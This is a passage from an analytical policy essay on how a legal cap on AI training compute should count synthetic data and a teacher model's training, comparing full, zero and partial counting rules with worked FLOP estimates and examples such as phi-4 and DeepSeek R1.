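3. The developers filtered the results. They ran generated code against tests. For questions without a reliable answer, they generated several answers and kept the most common one. They dropped questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or all differed (too hard or unclear).
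4. The student trained on the remaining text with the ordinary next-token loss.

Synthetic text gives the student less information than distillation would, because each position shows one token instead of the generator's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. But if the generator samples each token from those probabilities, the student's ordinary loss, averaged over many samples, equals the distillation loss, so unfiltered synthetic data is a noisy form of distillation. Filtering changes what the student learns, usually for the better, because it removes many of the generator's mistakes.

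For a cap, the practical differences between text and stored predictions matter more. At about four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens of text fill 400 gigabytes. Storing 100 predictions for each token, as Lambert and Luccioni did, would take about 60 terabytes. A student model can train on the text whatever vocabulary it uses. The student's developer can buy the text, mix it with human writing and train on it years later, when the generator may no longer exist.

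### When the generator is an ancestor

Developers use models to prepare training data in several ways, and some pass on much more of the model than others:

| What the model does | What the student learns from | Is the model an ancestor? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes worked solutions or other new text | the model's text | yes |
| Rewrites web pages | human content in the model's words | yes |
| Filters or grades human text | human text | no |
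| Builds practice environments | the student's own attempts | only if the model also writes solutions or scores attempts |

Rewritten pages are a borderline case because the facts come from a human author but the rewriting model adds something of its own. Abdin and colleagues had a model find chains of reasoning in books, papers and code and turn them into questions and answers. Training on the result could be far more effective than training on the original text. A rule based only on whether a model wrote the tokens is also easier to apply than one based on how much the model changed.

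Filtering text gives a model much less influence than writing it. Keeping or dropping a document conveys at most one bit of information, however long the document is. Phi-4's developers, for example, filtered web pages with small classifiers trained on about a million annotations by a language model. A reward model, by contrast, can steer the student towards particular answers because it repeatedly scores the student's own answers.

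Filtering can still use a lot of compute. A 70-billion-parameter model that read 10 trillion tokens to grade them would use 1.4e24 FLOP. A cap can count this compute without treating the compute used to train the filter as inherited by the new model.

More recently, developers have used models to create practice environments. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate tools, tasks and grading rubrics for post-training. When another model only sets the tasks, the model being trained learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the other model's answers.

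### What generation costs

Suppose a generator with 70 billion weights writes 100 billion tokens and the developer keeps them all. At 2P FLOP per token, this takes 1.4e22 FLOP. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, the generator has to write a trillion tokens, which takes 1.4e23 FLOP. A judge of the same size that reads every sample adds another 1.4e23 FLOP.

Training a student with 8 billion weights once on the 100 billion accepted tokens takes 4.8e21 FLOP. Generation therefore uses about 3 times as much compute as training if the developer keeps every sample, and 29 times as much if it keeps one in ten.

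Prompts add to the compute used, because a model uses about as many FLOP to read a token as to write one. Rewriting a page takes roughly 4P FLOP per output token, since the model reads the original and writes a version of similar length. Each round of self-revision adds more reading and writing.

Developers can train on the same synthetic text many times after generating it once. Synthetic text and web rewrites made up 55% of phi-4's training tokens, or about 5.5 trillion, but only 580 billion were unique. Training passed over the main synthetic datasets almost 14 times. An inspector who multiplied all 5.5 trillion tokens by the generator's compute per token would overstate the generation compute more than ninefold.

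Phi-4 has 14 billion weights and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took 8.4e23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took about a quarter as much, or 2.1e23 FLOP, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Phi-4 would be legal under a cap of 1e24 FLOP unless the cap also counted generation, which would bring its total to 1.05e24.

The estimate, which has GPT-4o as the generator, is hard to check because OpenAI has not published that model's size. If the developers had discarded none of the generated text, 2.1e23 FLOP would correspond to a generator with roughly 180 to 260 billion active weights, depending on which token count from the phi-4 report one uses.

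### How much ability passes through text

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues gave good reason to doubt that imitation worked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks the imitation data did not cover.

Later results are much stronger. DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the scores of the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

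| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), citing the models' documentation, describes fine-tuning these students on samples of R1's output, which makes this a case of synthetic data. Epoch AI instead says they learned from R1's probabilities.

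The students were already capable before they trained on R1's text, so that text accounts for only part of each score. Two comparisons suggest that it accounts for a large part. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students outperformed both the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models and small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

The transfer took very little compute. At about 5,000 tokens per sample, the dataset had around 4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so generating the dataset took about 3e20 FLOP, not counting rejected samples. One pass over the data by the largest student took 7.7e20 FLOP. Epoch AI puts R1's total training compute at 4e24 FLOP, more than 10,000 times the generation compute. In the earlier distillation example, training the teacher took only three times as much compute as running it. Whether to count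 teacher-training compute therefore matters far more when a small dataset transfers the ability.

Synthetic text transfers some abilities better than others. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA (56.1 to 50.6) and the MATH benchmark (80.4 to 74.6), but much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (3.0 to 39.4). Abdin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 13-billion-weight model only on synthetic text. It scored 4.9 points higher on MATH than the previous phi model, whose training data also included web text, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

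Abdin and colleagues take phi-4's lead over its teacher as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. Filtering is a likely reason for the lead, since running code and comparing several answers can make the accepted solutions more reliable than the teacher's average attempt. The developers also trained phi-4 for about 10 trillion tokens, much of that on human text, so not all of its abilities come from the teacher.

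*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how far such methods could help companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's output improves compute efficiency several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. The R1 students appear to show a several-fold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA and a far larger one on MATH, so the estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. Across a broader set of tests, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the benefit of synthetic data, which was only part of the method.

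It also expects limits, because small student models lose more of the teacher's ability, companies can keep their best models private, and broad reasoning skills probably still require large-scale reinforcement learning.

Even a threefold gain would be a serious problem for a cap, because a developer could stay at 1e24 FLOP and match a model that would otherwise take 3e24. Generating a dataset the size of R1's would add only 0.03% of the cap to the record. A dataset of 100 billion tokens, about what Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have gathered from Anthropic's Claude, would add only 1.4% if it came from a 70-billion-weight model and nothing was discarded. Generation compute is worth counting because it can be large, as with phi-4, but it does not measure how much ability the student receives.

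### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's two best-known models of this period each helped to train the other. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and DeepSeek's own paper on R1 together give the main steps:

1. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, with 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3e24 FLOP.
2. It trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning.
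3. R1-Zero wrote some of the worked solutions used to train an intermediate reasoning model.
4. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach reasoning to V3-Base's other descendant, the finished V3.
5. It went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then applied more reinforcement learning. The result was R1. The finished V3 had a part in this too, because DeepSeek prompted V3 to produce and judge the 66,000 pairs of answers behind one of R1's reward models.

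Because the lineage graph lists these checkpoints separately, V3-Base's 3.3e24 FLOP enters each finished model's record once.

Because of the fifth step, a rule that follows only weights would miss R1's links to R1-Zero and the intermediate model. R1's weights descend from V3-Base, and what the other two models learned from reinforcement learning reached R1 through text.

Suppose a developer has a base model with 20 billion weights and a record of 6e23 FLOP. It spends 5e23 FLOP on reinforcement learning on a branch, bringing that branch to 1.1e24, above a cap of 1e24. The branch then writes 4 billion tokens of solutions, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base on them. Writing and training together take 6.4e20 FLOP. If the new model's record counted only this compute and the base's, it would total about 6.01e23 and omit the 5e23 that produced the model's reasoning ability. A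 cap therefore has to count the generator's training, at least when the generator branched from the same base as the new model.

### Data a model generates for itself

This gap doesn't arise when a model learns from its own latest output, because the generator's training is already in the record. Only the compute used to generate the data is new, though it can be by far the larger part of the total, as in the AlphaGo Zero case that Erben and colleagues describe.

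For language models, generation usually takes a smaller share of the compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts. The maximum length of an attempt was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after that. If every attempt had reached the maximum, the model would have written about 2.1e11 tokens. Generating them would have taken 1.6e22 FLOP, and training on them 4.7e22 FLOP.

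The total, 6.3e22 FLOP, is about 2% of the compute used to pretrain V3-Base, far below Epoch AI's estimate of a fifth. The simple formula understates the compute needed for very long answers, but probably not by a factor of ten. If the 2% figure is right, a 15% exemption for small changes would have covered R1-Zero as well as o1-high.

A developer can also store a model's attempts and sell them. These are ordinary synthetic data for the buyer, because the buyer's record does not already include the compute used to train the model that made them.

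### Whether generation compute can be traced

Some in the industry argue that generation compute should not count because nobody can trace it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the requirement to count it. The submission argues that developers rarely put a whole synthetic dataset into the final mixture, and that it is "technically infeasible to isolate" the compute behind the portions they use.

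But a rule can count the compute used to generate all the samples, including discarded ones, without isolating those portions. The Commission's guidelines do this. It would be too harsh on a developer that chose which samples to keep at random, but that developer could avoid this by generating only what it needs. A rule that allowed a reduction for random selection would encourage developers to claim that their selection was random.

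According to the submission, developers must already track training compute, for example to work out energy consumption. They could log the compute they use to generate synthetic data on their own chips in the same way.

Rough estimates would often be good enough. If phi-4's true generation compute were twice Epoch AI's estimate, its total would be 1.26e24 FLOP instead of 1.05e24. That 20% increase is within the 30% error that the Commission's guidelines accept. For most models, generation is a smaller share of the total, so the same mistake would change the total less.

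The objection is stronger for data that a developer buys or downloads. Erben and colleagues point out that the makers of UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers, used 17 models, many of them closed models whose training compute is undisclosed. The AI Office proposed to accept documented estimates in such cases.

Letting developers choose their own assumptions suits a threshold that triggers paperwork. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to choose favourable ones, so the regulator should set default values. It might assume that the generator has 200 billion active weights and that one in ten of the tokens it generates is kept. A dataset of 100 billion tokens would then add 4e23 FLOP to the record unless its maker documented a lower figure, so buyers would soon ask for that documentation.

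### Publishing a dataset to exempt it

The Commission's exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data would be a serious weakness in a cap. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-weight student on 2.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3e23 FLOP. A 70-billion-weight generator writes 6 trillion tokens for the student, and the developer keeps a tenth of them. Generating the tokens takes another 8.4e23 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.14e24. If the developer publishes the tokens it kept before training, the recorded total falls to 3e23. The model is then legal under a cap of 1e24, and the developer has 7e23 FLOP left for further training.

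Publishing the data has a drawback, since rivals can use it, but a rival that starts training only when the data appears is a whole training run behind. Under a cap, companies might even prefer to share. If ten of them each spent 1e24 FLOP on generation and published the results, all ten could train on data that took 1e25 FLOP to generate without counting any of that compute.

The waiting period that Casper and colleagues suggest for recently released resources would stop a developer from publishing data the day before a run, but it would not stop the ten companies, because a worked solution is still useful six months later. Denying the exemption only to the company that generated the data would not stop them either, since each could train on the other nine companies' datasets.

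The Commission's reason for the exemption is that synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. This holds for stray synthetic text on the web, because no developer could work out the compute behind it. DeepSeek, for example, says that it did not deliberately use synthetic data to pretrain V3-Base, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

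A cap should exempt only stray model-written text in general web collections. Synthetic datasets with a name and a known origin, such as those that supplied R1's solutions for Meta's CWM, should count for everyone who trains on them, at the publisher's documented figure or the regulator's default. Counting them would barely affect honest users, since a dataset the size of DeepSeek's R1 dataset adds only 0.03% of a 1e24 FLOP cap.

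## The case for counting a teacher's training in full, and the case against counting it

Generating a training dataset can take so little compute that a student model's legality depends on whether the rule counts the teacher's own training. Aguirre would count all of it, while the European Commission's guidelines exclude it for distillation. Aguirre wants a prohibition, whereas the Commission only has to decide which developers have extra duties. Several arguments on each side work for one of these purposes and fail for the other.

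### Why the teacher's training might count in full

A student model gets part of its ability from its teacher, which acquired that ability through training. Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. A rule that left out the teacher's training would count only 40% of the compute normally needed to match such a student's performance.

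Ignoring the teacher's training would also let developers hide compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains an "incognito" model above a legal threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller model for sale. Suppose the hidden teacher has 300 billion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6e25 FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2e24 FLOP, and running the teacher on those tokens takes another 6e24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 7.2e24 FLOP, below the 1e25 threshold for systemic risk. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 4.3e25.

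Pistillo and Villalobos note that this route depends heavily on whether regulators check models that a developer never deploys. In the EU, the developer might argue that regulators have no right to check them. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A teacher that is only ever used internally might fall under that exception, unless the Commission treated teacher and student as one model.

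Casper and colleagues base their case for counting the teacher's training on the example of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but that figure excluded the cost of training R1, the model from which V3 was partly distilled. DeepSeek did not report R1's training cost. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost of V3 was much higher. They warn that an accounting standard with the same gap would encourage developers to move compute into whatever activities it exempted.

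The incentive they describe is real, but the correction for V3 may be small. R1 descends from V3-Base, so counting each training run only once would add just the training specific to the R1 series. The two estimates given earlier for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning are about 2% and 20% of V3-Base's pretraining compute. The later steps would add more.

Casper and colleagues would not count every teacher, either. They exempt public resources, including open models, partly because anyone can use an open model, so its capability is a minimum that everyone can reach without effort. R1's training would therefore count for DeepSeek but not for a rival who downloaded R1 and used it in the same way. That is reasonable if the purpose is to measure the size of a project. If the purpose is to cap capability, however, two identical student models would be recorded as having used different amounts of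 compute.

Aguirre's definition, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, has no exemption for open models. He would leave out a computation only if there were a clear reason to think it made no difference, and would stop tracing the models that produced the data only where a human significantly changed the input. A cap would need a stricter rule for when tracing stops, because a developer could pay people to edit a teacher's solutions and then claim that the teacher was no longer an ancestor.

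### Why it might not count at all

Researchers who study efficiency often leave out the teacher's training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), for example, calculates the compute for distillation by adding the amount used to run the teacher to the amount used to train the student. Three arguments might justify doing the same in law.

One argument against counting the teacher's training is that the teacher already has its own record. If a company sells a teacher that exceeds the EU threshold, it already has to evaluate that model, and adding the teacher's FLOP to every small student would create more paperwork. But tests of the teacher do not cover a student that surpasses it, and a hidden teacher may never have been tested. The argument is stronger under a prohibition, because every new teacher must itself obey the cap. The hidden teacher with 3.6e25 FLOP is therefore illegal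 even without a rule about ancestry, though inspectors still have to find it. The remaining problem is that separate records do not limit the compute that accumulates when legal models teach one another.

Another argument against counting the teacher's training is that it would have happened anyway. A company that built a 70-billion-weight model to sell spends nothing extra on that model's training by later using it as a teacher. This argument has some force if legal duties are meant to fall on companies with large training budgets, since the company's budget is the same however many students it trains. But it fails under a cap on capability, because selling the teacher doesn't change how much the student learns from it. An inspector also can't check what a developer would have done, and any developer could put its teacher on sale just for appearances.

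The third argument is that outsiders cannot know how much compute went into someone else's model. This is a serious difficulty under current laws, because a developer who buys access to a closed model usually cannot obtain the figure. Casper and colleagues would allow documented estimates. They also recommend a separate cost threshold, because a developer can prove what it paid for queries even when the compute behind them is secret.

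A prohibition could remove much of that difficulty. Under MIRI's proposal, developers would have to declare training runs above 1e22 FLOP and get approval in advance, so the authority would already hold the figures for most new teachers. It could add a teacher's total to a student's and tell the student's developer only whether the result was legal. The teacher's owner would not have to reveal its figures to a customer. The authority would need default values for models from before the agreement whose compute was never disclosed.

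### Older teachers above the cap

The claim that every teacher obeys the cap has a large exception, because MIRI would let people keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained with more than 1e24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5e24. Both have publicly available weights, so developers could legally run them as teachers.

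MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limits of 1e24 FLOP for any training and 1e23 for post-training. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, which does not seem to include a teacher writing text. They also classify any training of an older model as post-training. Oddly, these rules would let a developer use 9e23 FLOP to train a new model on R1's answers, but not 2e23 to train R1 further.

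The draft contains another control that could prevent this. Runs above 1e22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and Scher and colleagues include data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. The coalition of treaty members could refuse to approve training on the output of models above the cap. This rule would not cover smaller runs, which can still transfer a lot of capability. Generating DeepSeek's dataset of R1 solutions and fine-tuning its largest student on it took roughly 1e21 FLOP in total, a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts.

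Under a cap of 1e24, full counting would make every student of R1 illegal, because R1's training alone used four times the limit. That is defensible for a large new model, but it seems excessive for a 1.5-billion-weight student that is far weaker than R1, which anyone could still use.

### The exhausted allowance

The same problem affects teachers that obey the cap. The 70-billion-weight teacher from the distillation example has a record of 8.4e23 FLOP. Under full counting, each of its students has 1.6e23 FLOP left for its own training and for running the teacher. The 8-billion-weight student needs 3.8e23 FLOP for its planned 2 trillion tokens, so it has to stop at about 850 billion tokens. If the teacher had used its full allowance of 1e24 FLOP, it could not legally have any students.

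Counting a teacher's training in full would forbid a lot of harmless work. A company might want to train a small model to sort customer emails, using 10 million tokens of examples from a teacher whose training compute is already at the cap. Generating the examples would take about 1.4e18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the cap, but the email sorter would be illegal. The company could still sort the emails with the teacher, which is more capable and costs more to run.

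A safety tool, such as a small model that detects dangerous requests, would have the same difficulty if a teacher wrote its training examples. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, provided the developer gives an auditable justification. The exemption could cover the detector, but not the email sorter.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by saving a checkpoint partway through training and using it as the teacher. The 70-billion-weight teacher had used 4.2e23 FLOP halfway through its training, so a student taught by that checkpoint could train on all 2 trillion tokens and finish at about 8e23 FLOP, within the cap. The earlier checkpoint would predict text less well, but a small student might lose little from that and could even benefit, because of the capacity gap.

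How much full counting would restrict developers also depends on the cap. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives 1e27 FLOP as an example of a limit, and the 70-billion-weight teacher would use less than a thousandth of it. His rule would mainly affect students of the largest models. At MIRI's limit, it would affect students of many models that companies and researchers already use.

A defender of full counting could reply that reusing weights has the same result, since nobody may train a model further once it has reached the cap. But a child built from its parent's weights starts with everything the parent learned, whereas a student may have seen only a few million tokens of its teacher's text. Full counting treats 10 million tokens from a teacher the same as 2 trillion.

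### A chain of legal generations

Zero counting has the opposite fault. Suppose a developer pretrains a 20-billion-weight model with 6e23 FLOP and uses another 3.9e23 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9e23. This model writes 4 billion tokens of solutions. The developer then pretrains a second model from random weights, fine-tunes it on the solutions, and gives it another 3.9e23 of reinforcement learning. The second model teaches a third, and so on. Writing the solutions and training on them adds only 6.4e20 FLOP per generation, so every model stays just below a cap of 1e24:

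| Generation | Reinforcement learning in the whole chain (FLOP) | Record under zero counting | Record under full counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9e23 | 9.9e23 | 9.9e23 |
| 2 | 7.8e23 | 9.9e23 | 2.0e24 |
| 3 | 1.2e24 | 9.9e23 | 3.0e24 |
| 5 | 2.0e24 | 9.9e23 | 5.0e24 |
| 10 | 3.9e24 | 9.9e23 | 9.9e24 |

Counting a generator's training only when it shares a base with the student would not stop this, because each generation has a new base. The money and time required would not stop it either. MIRI calculates that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running at full speed would take 730 days to reach 1e24 FLOP. At half speed, a thousand H100s would take a little over three weeks, so a developer could train ten generations in about eight months for roughly $10 million, at $1 million a run.

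The effective total of reinforcement learning in a chain of models depends on how much each generation passes on. As a rough model, suppose each new student keeps a fixed share q of the reinforcement learning accumulated before it. After many generations, the effective total approaches 1/(1 − q) times what one generation uses, which is twice that amount if students keep half and ten times if they keep nine tenths.

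Experiments with reinforcement learning agents suggest that the share can be high. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one in which an agent with expert teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, then surpassed its final performance by 42.2%. In other work they cite, researchers reused earlier agents to match the previous model with 10 to 15 times less compute and surpass it with 2 to 5 times less. If language models behaved similarly, each generation could match its teacher using a small part of its compute allowance and use the rest to surpass it. But these agents were not language models, and the results cover only a single transfer from teacher to student.

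*Distillation Scaling Laws* gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. The capacity gap depends on how far the teacher's loss is below the loss the student could reach alone, so it can occur between two models of the same size. If the chain worked, each teacher would be further ahead of what its student could reach alone, and so harder for the student to imitate. The researchers measured loss on web text, not reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the chain would stop on its own.

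A regulator could not rely on it. The developer needs no secret model and breaks no rule. If a chain in which each model teaches the next works even moderately well, counting none of the teacher's training turns a cumulative cap into a cap on each generation. Counting all of it stops the chain at the second model, which would inherit 9.9e23 FLOP and have almost none of the cap left for its own training.

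### One teacher in many records

Critics of full counting may object that it counts the same compute repeatedly. Suppose the teacher with 8.4e23 FLOP has five students, and each uses 1.5e23 FLOP for its own training and for running the teacher. Each student's record is 9.9e23 FLOP, and the five records add up to 4.95e24, although the teacher and students together used only 1.59e24.

Counting a teacher's full training compute toward each of its students is not an error when the cap applies to each lineage, just as five cousins can all correctly list the same grandmother in their family trees. The cap limits the compute used to produce one student and its ancestors, so the teacher's other students don't affect the total.

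Counting the teacher's training in full in each student's record becomes an error if someone adds up the records to find how much compute a company or country has used. A national total should count each training run and each batch of generated data once, which gives 1.59e24 here. Adding the students' records would overstate the total about threefold, even before including the teacher's own record. A treaty that limits both individual models and national totals therefore needs two sums from the same list of runs.

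### Inheriting legal status instead of FLOP

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that if a teacher is above the threshold, its student should be subject to the same legal requirements, whatever the student's own compute total. This would avoid adding up the teacher's compute. New York's original RAISE Act used a version of this rule.

Counting the teacher's training in full works well as a trigger for duties, because the regulator does not need the teacher's exact compute. A harmless student may have to undergo some unnecessary tests, but its developer can still train and sell it. There would also be few teachers to track. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 1e25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 1e24. They caution that the number of developers using such teachers could grow quickly, because distillation takes few resources.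 A team of six, for example, developed Orca, a 13-billion-weight model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

However, a small difference in a teacher's compute can decide whether the rule applies. Under the EU threshold, a teacher at 1.01e25 FLOP would pass on all its duties, while one at 9.9e24 would pass on none. As Pistillo and Villalobos word it, the rule may also fail to cover a student's own student, as New York's clause did. To prevent this, each student would have to pass the status on to its own students, and over time it could spread to a large share of all models.

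Inherited status would achieve less under a prohibition. If an illegal teacher's students were also illegal, a developer would lose the benefit of hiding the teacher. But every model in the ten-generation chain has a legal teacher, so it inherits only legal status.

Inherited status would be more useful for older models above the cap. MIRI's draft already limits their further training to 1e23 FLOP, and their students could inherit that limit. A new model that learned from R1 could then use a tenth of the compute that the draft would otherwise allow, and the compute for running R1 would count toward that limit. This would be milder than full counting, which would forbid the new model. The authority also would not need to know exactly how much compute R1 took to train. The new model's students would have to inherit the limit too, or a developer could escape it by adding one more generation.

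## Ways to count part of a teacher's compute

Full counting can leave a teacher's students with no compute of their own, while zero counting lets a chain of legal models accumulate compute without limit. A rule that counts part of the teacher's compute might avoid both faults. Six such rules are easiest to compare on one case, the 8-billion-weight student and 70-billion-weight teacher from the distillation example:

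- student training: 9.6e22 FLOP
- generation compute: 2.8e23 FLOP
- teacher-training compute: 8.4e23 FLOP

Regulators or researchers have proposed three of the six methods: counting only generation compute, estimating the compute needed to reach equal performance without a teacher, and lowering the cap for models that learn from a teacher. The other three were constructed for comparison. Each adds part of the teacher's training compute to the student's own training compute and the full generation compute. That part is allocated by use, divided among the students, or set by a fixed discount.

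### Generation compute only

record = student training + generation compute = 3.8e23 FLOP

The European Commission's guidelines treat a distilled student this way. Applying the rule requires only the teacher's size and the number of tokens it processed, including any the developer discarded. A developer who queries a closed model may know neither, but Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from its market price.

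The rule's weakness is that developers can move compute from generation into the teacher's training. They can do this by overtraining a small teacher or by putting an intermediate model between teacher and student. Suppose the 70-billion-weight teacher first trains a 10-billion-weight intermediate model on 2 trillion tokens, and that model then trains the student. Running the intermediate model takes only 4e22 FLOP, so the student's record falls to 1.4e23 FLOP. The 2.8e23 FLOP for running the large teacher now counts toward the intermediate model's record, but not toward the records of the students it trains, however many there are.

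### A share of the teacher's training by use

record = student training + generation compute + teacher training × (student's tokens / all tokens the teacher has processed since its training)

Companies often write off a machine in a similar way, by spreading its price over the units it produces. If the student used 2 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens that the teacher ever processed, it inherits 10% of the teacher's training compute, or 8.4e22 FLOP. The student's record is then 4.6e23 FLOP.

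The regulator needs a lifetime count of the teacher's use. The owner of a closed model could supply one, but nobody could count the use of a model with public weights, because anyone can run a copy. The count also keeps growing. A student that uses a new teacher before anyone else inherits 100% of its training, so the student has a record of 1.2e24 and is illegal under a cap of 1e24. If the regulator updated the share later, the student would become legal once the teacher had enough customers, even though the student's weights hadn't changed.

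Inflating the count with useless queries takes a lot of compute when the student's dataset is large. To reduce the student's share of a new teacher's tokens from 100% to 10%, a developer would have to run the teacher on another 18 trillion tokens, which takes 2.5e24 FLOP. A dataset of 4 billion tokens, about the size of the one DeepSeek made with R1, would need much less: 36 billion other tokens, or 5e21 FLOP. With a popular teacher, the developer wouldn't need useless queries, since 4 billion tokens out of 20 trillion is 0.02%, and the student would inherit only 1.7e20 FLOP. The rule therefore counts the least compute when a small amount of text transfers a lot of ability.

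### The teacher's training divided among its students

record = student training + generation compute + teacher training / number of students

With five students, each inherits 1.7e23 FLOP of the teacher's training compute, and the student in the example has a record of 5.4e23 FLOP. Dividing by the number of students comes from the energy accounting in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, where it helps show whether a teacher was worth running. But each student learns from all of the teacher's output, so the division understates what each received.

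As a legal rule, division is also the easiest of the six to defeat. A developer with one real student has a record of 1.2e24 FLOP, above the cap. Training one dummy student as well halves the amount the real student inherits and lowers the record to 8.0e23 FLOP. The dummy could have a million weights and learn from a million tokens, which takes about 1.4e17 FLOP, nearly all of it for running the teacher. With 99 dummies, the real student would inherit 8.4e21 FLOP.

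A regulator could set a minimum size for the students it counts, but developers would then train dummy students of exactly that size. The regulator would also need a date on which to count students and a complete register of them, but the register would always be incomplete for a teacher with public weights.

### A fixed discount

record = student training + generation compute + s × teacher's record

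Here s is a share that the regulator sets in advance. If s is one half, the student inherits 4.2e23 FLOP and has a record of 8.0e23 FLOP. The regulator needs only the teacher's record, and the result does not depend on what anyone else does with the teacher.

Matthew Barnett used nearly the same formula in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), though to forecast progress and not as a legal rule:

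A(n) = C(n) + α × A(n − 1)

C(n) is the compute used to train generation n, and α is the share of the previous generation's value that survives. A(n) is the "adjusted compute", the compute needed to reach the same performance from scratch. Barnett concluded that reusing old models brings only modest gains, because training budgets had been growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, even perfect reuse multiplies a model's compute by at most 1.3, since each new budget is much larger than all the earlier ones combined.

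His conclusion does not hold under a cap. If compute grows by a factor of r per generation, the gain from reuse approaches r/(r − α). A binding cap stops compute from growing, so r falls to 1 and the gain approaches 1/(1 − α), which is twofold at α = 0.5 and tenfold at α = 0.9. Better algorithms would have some of the same effect as growing compute, but only a little if generations are weeks apart.

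The discount compounds along a chain, as α does in Barnett's formula. If the discount is one half, 50% of a model's training compute counts toward its student, 25% toward that student's student, and 12.5% toward the next model. Leaving generation compute aside, a developer could train a first model with 1e24 FLOP and then use 5e23 FLOP on each successive student indefinitely. Each model's record would be 1e24 FLOP, but after ten models the chain would have used 5.5e24 FLOP.

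Compounding would be harmless if the regulator knew that each student kept at most half of what its teacher had. If students kept nine tenths, the last models in a long chain would be as capable as a model trained with about five times the cap. Developers could also add links to the chain on purpose, for example by having a second model rewrite the teacher's text before the student trains on it.

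A flat discount prevents this. The regulator lists every training run in the lineage, as for merged models, and counts half the compute of each run that reached the student through a teacher, however many links lie between them. If the first model in a chain uses 1e24 FLOP, the second can use 5e23, the third 2.5e23, and so on, so the chain's total never exceeds 2e24. An ancestor that supplied both weights and predictions counts once, at the full rate for reused weights.

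A developer can exploit even the flat discount by replacing a weight link with a teacher link. Suppose a 20-billion-weight model is at the cap of 1e24 FLOP. Its developer distils it into a new model of the same size, starting from random weights and using 1 trillion tokens. Training the copy takes 1.2e23 FLOP and running the original takes 4e22. Adding half of the original's 1e24 brings the copy's record to 6.6e23, which leaves 3.4e23 for further training. The copy would probably be somewhat worse than the original, so the developer gains only if further training more than makes up the difference.

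### Compute for the same performance without a teacher

record = the compute that ordinary training would need to match the student

This rule counts what the student gained, by whatever method. Researchers already use several versions of the idea, including Barnett's adjusted compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the "compute-equivalent gain" of a technique as the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount.

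A May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 offers a legislative precedent. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 1e26 operations. The legislature dropped that wording from the final version.

The record can be estimated for the example from the formulas in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The paper's formula for ordinary training is

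L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where L is the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.220, A = 3355, B = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. The estimate takes three steps:

1. The formula gives the teacher a loss of about 1.72.
2. The paper's separate formula for distillation gives the student a loss of 1.867. Ordinary training on the same 2 trillion tokens would give 1.878.
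3. By ordinary training, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 3 trillion tokens to reach 1.867, which takes 1.4e23 FLOP.

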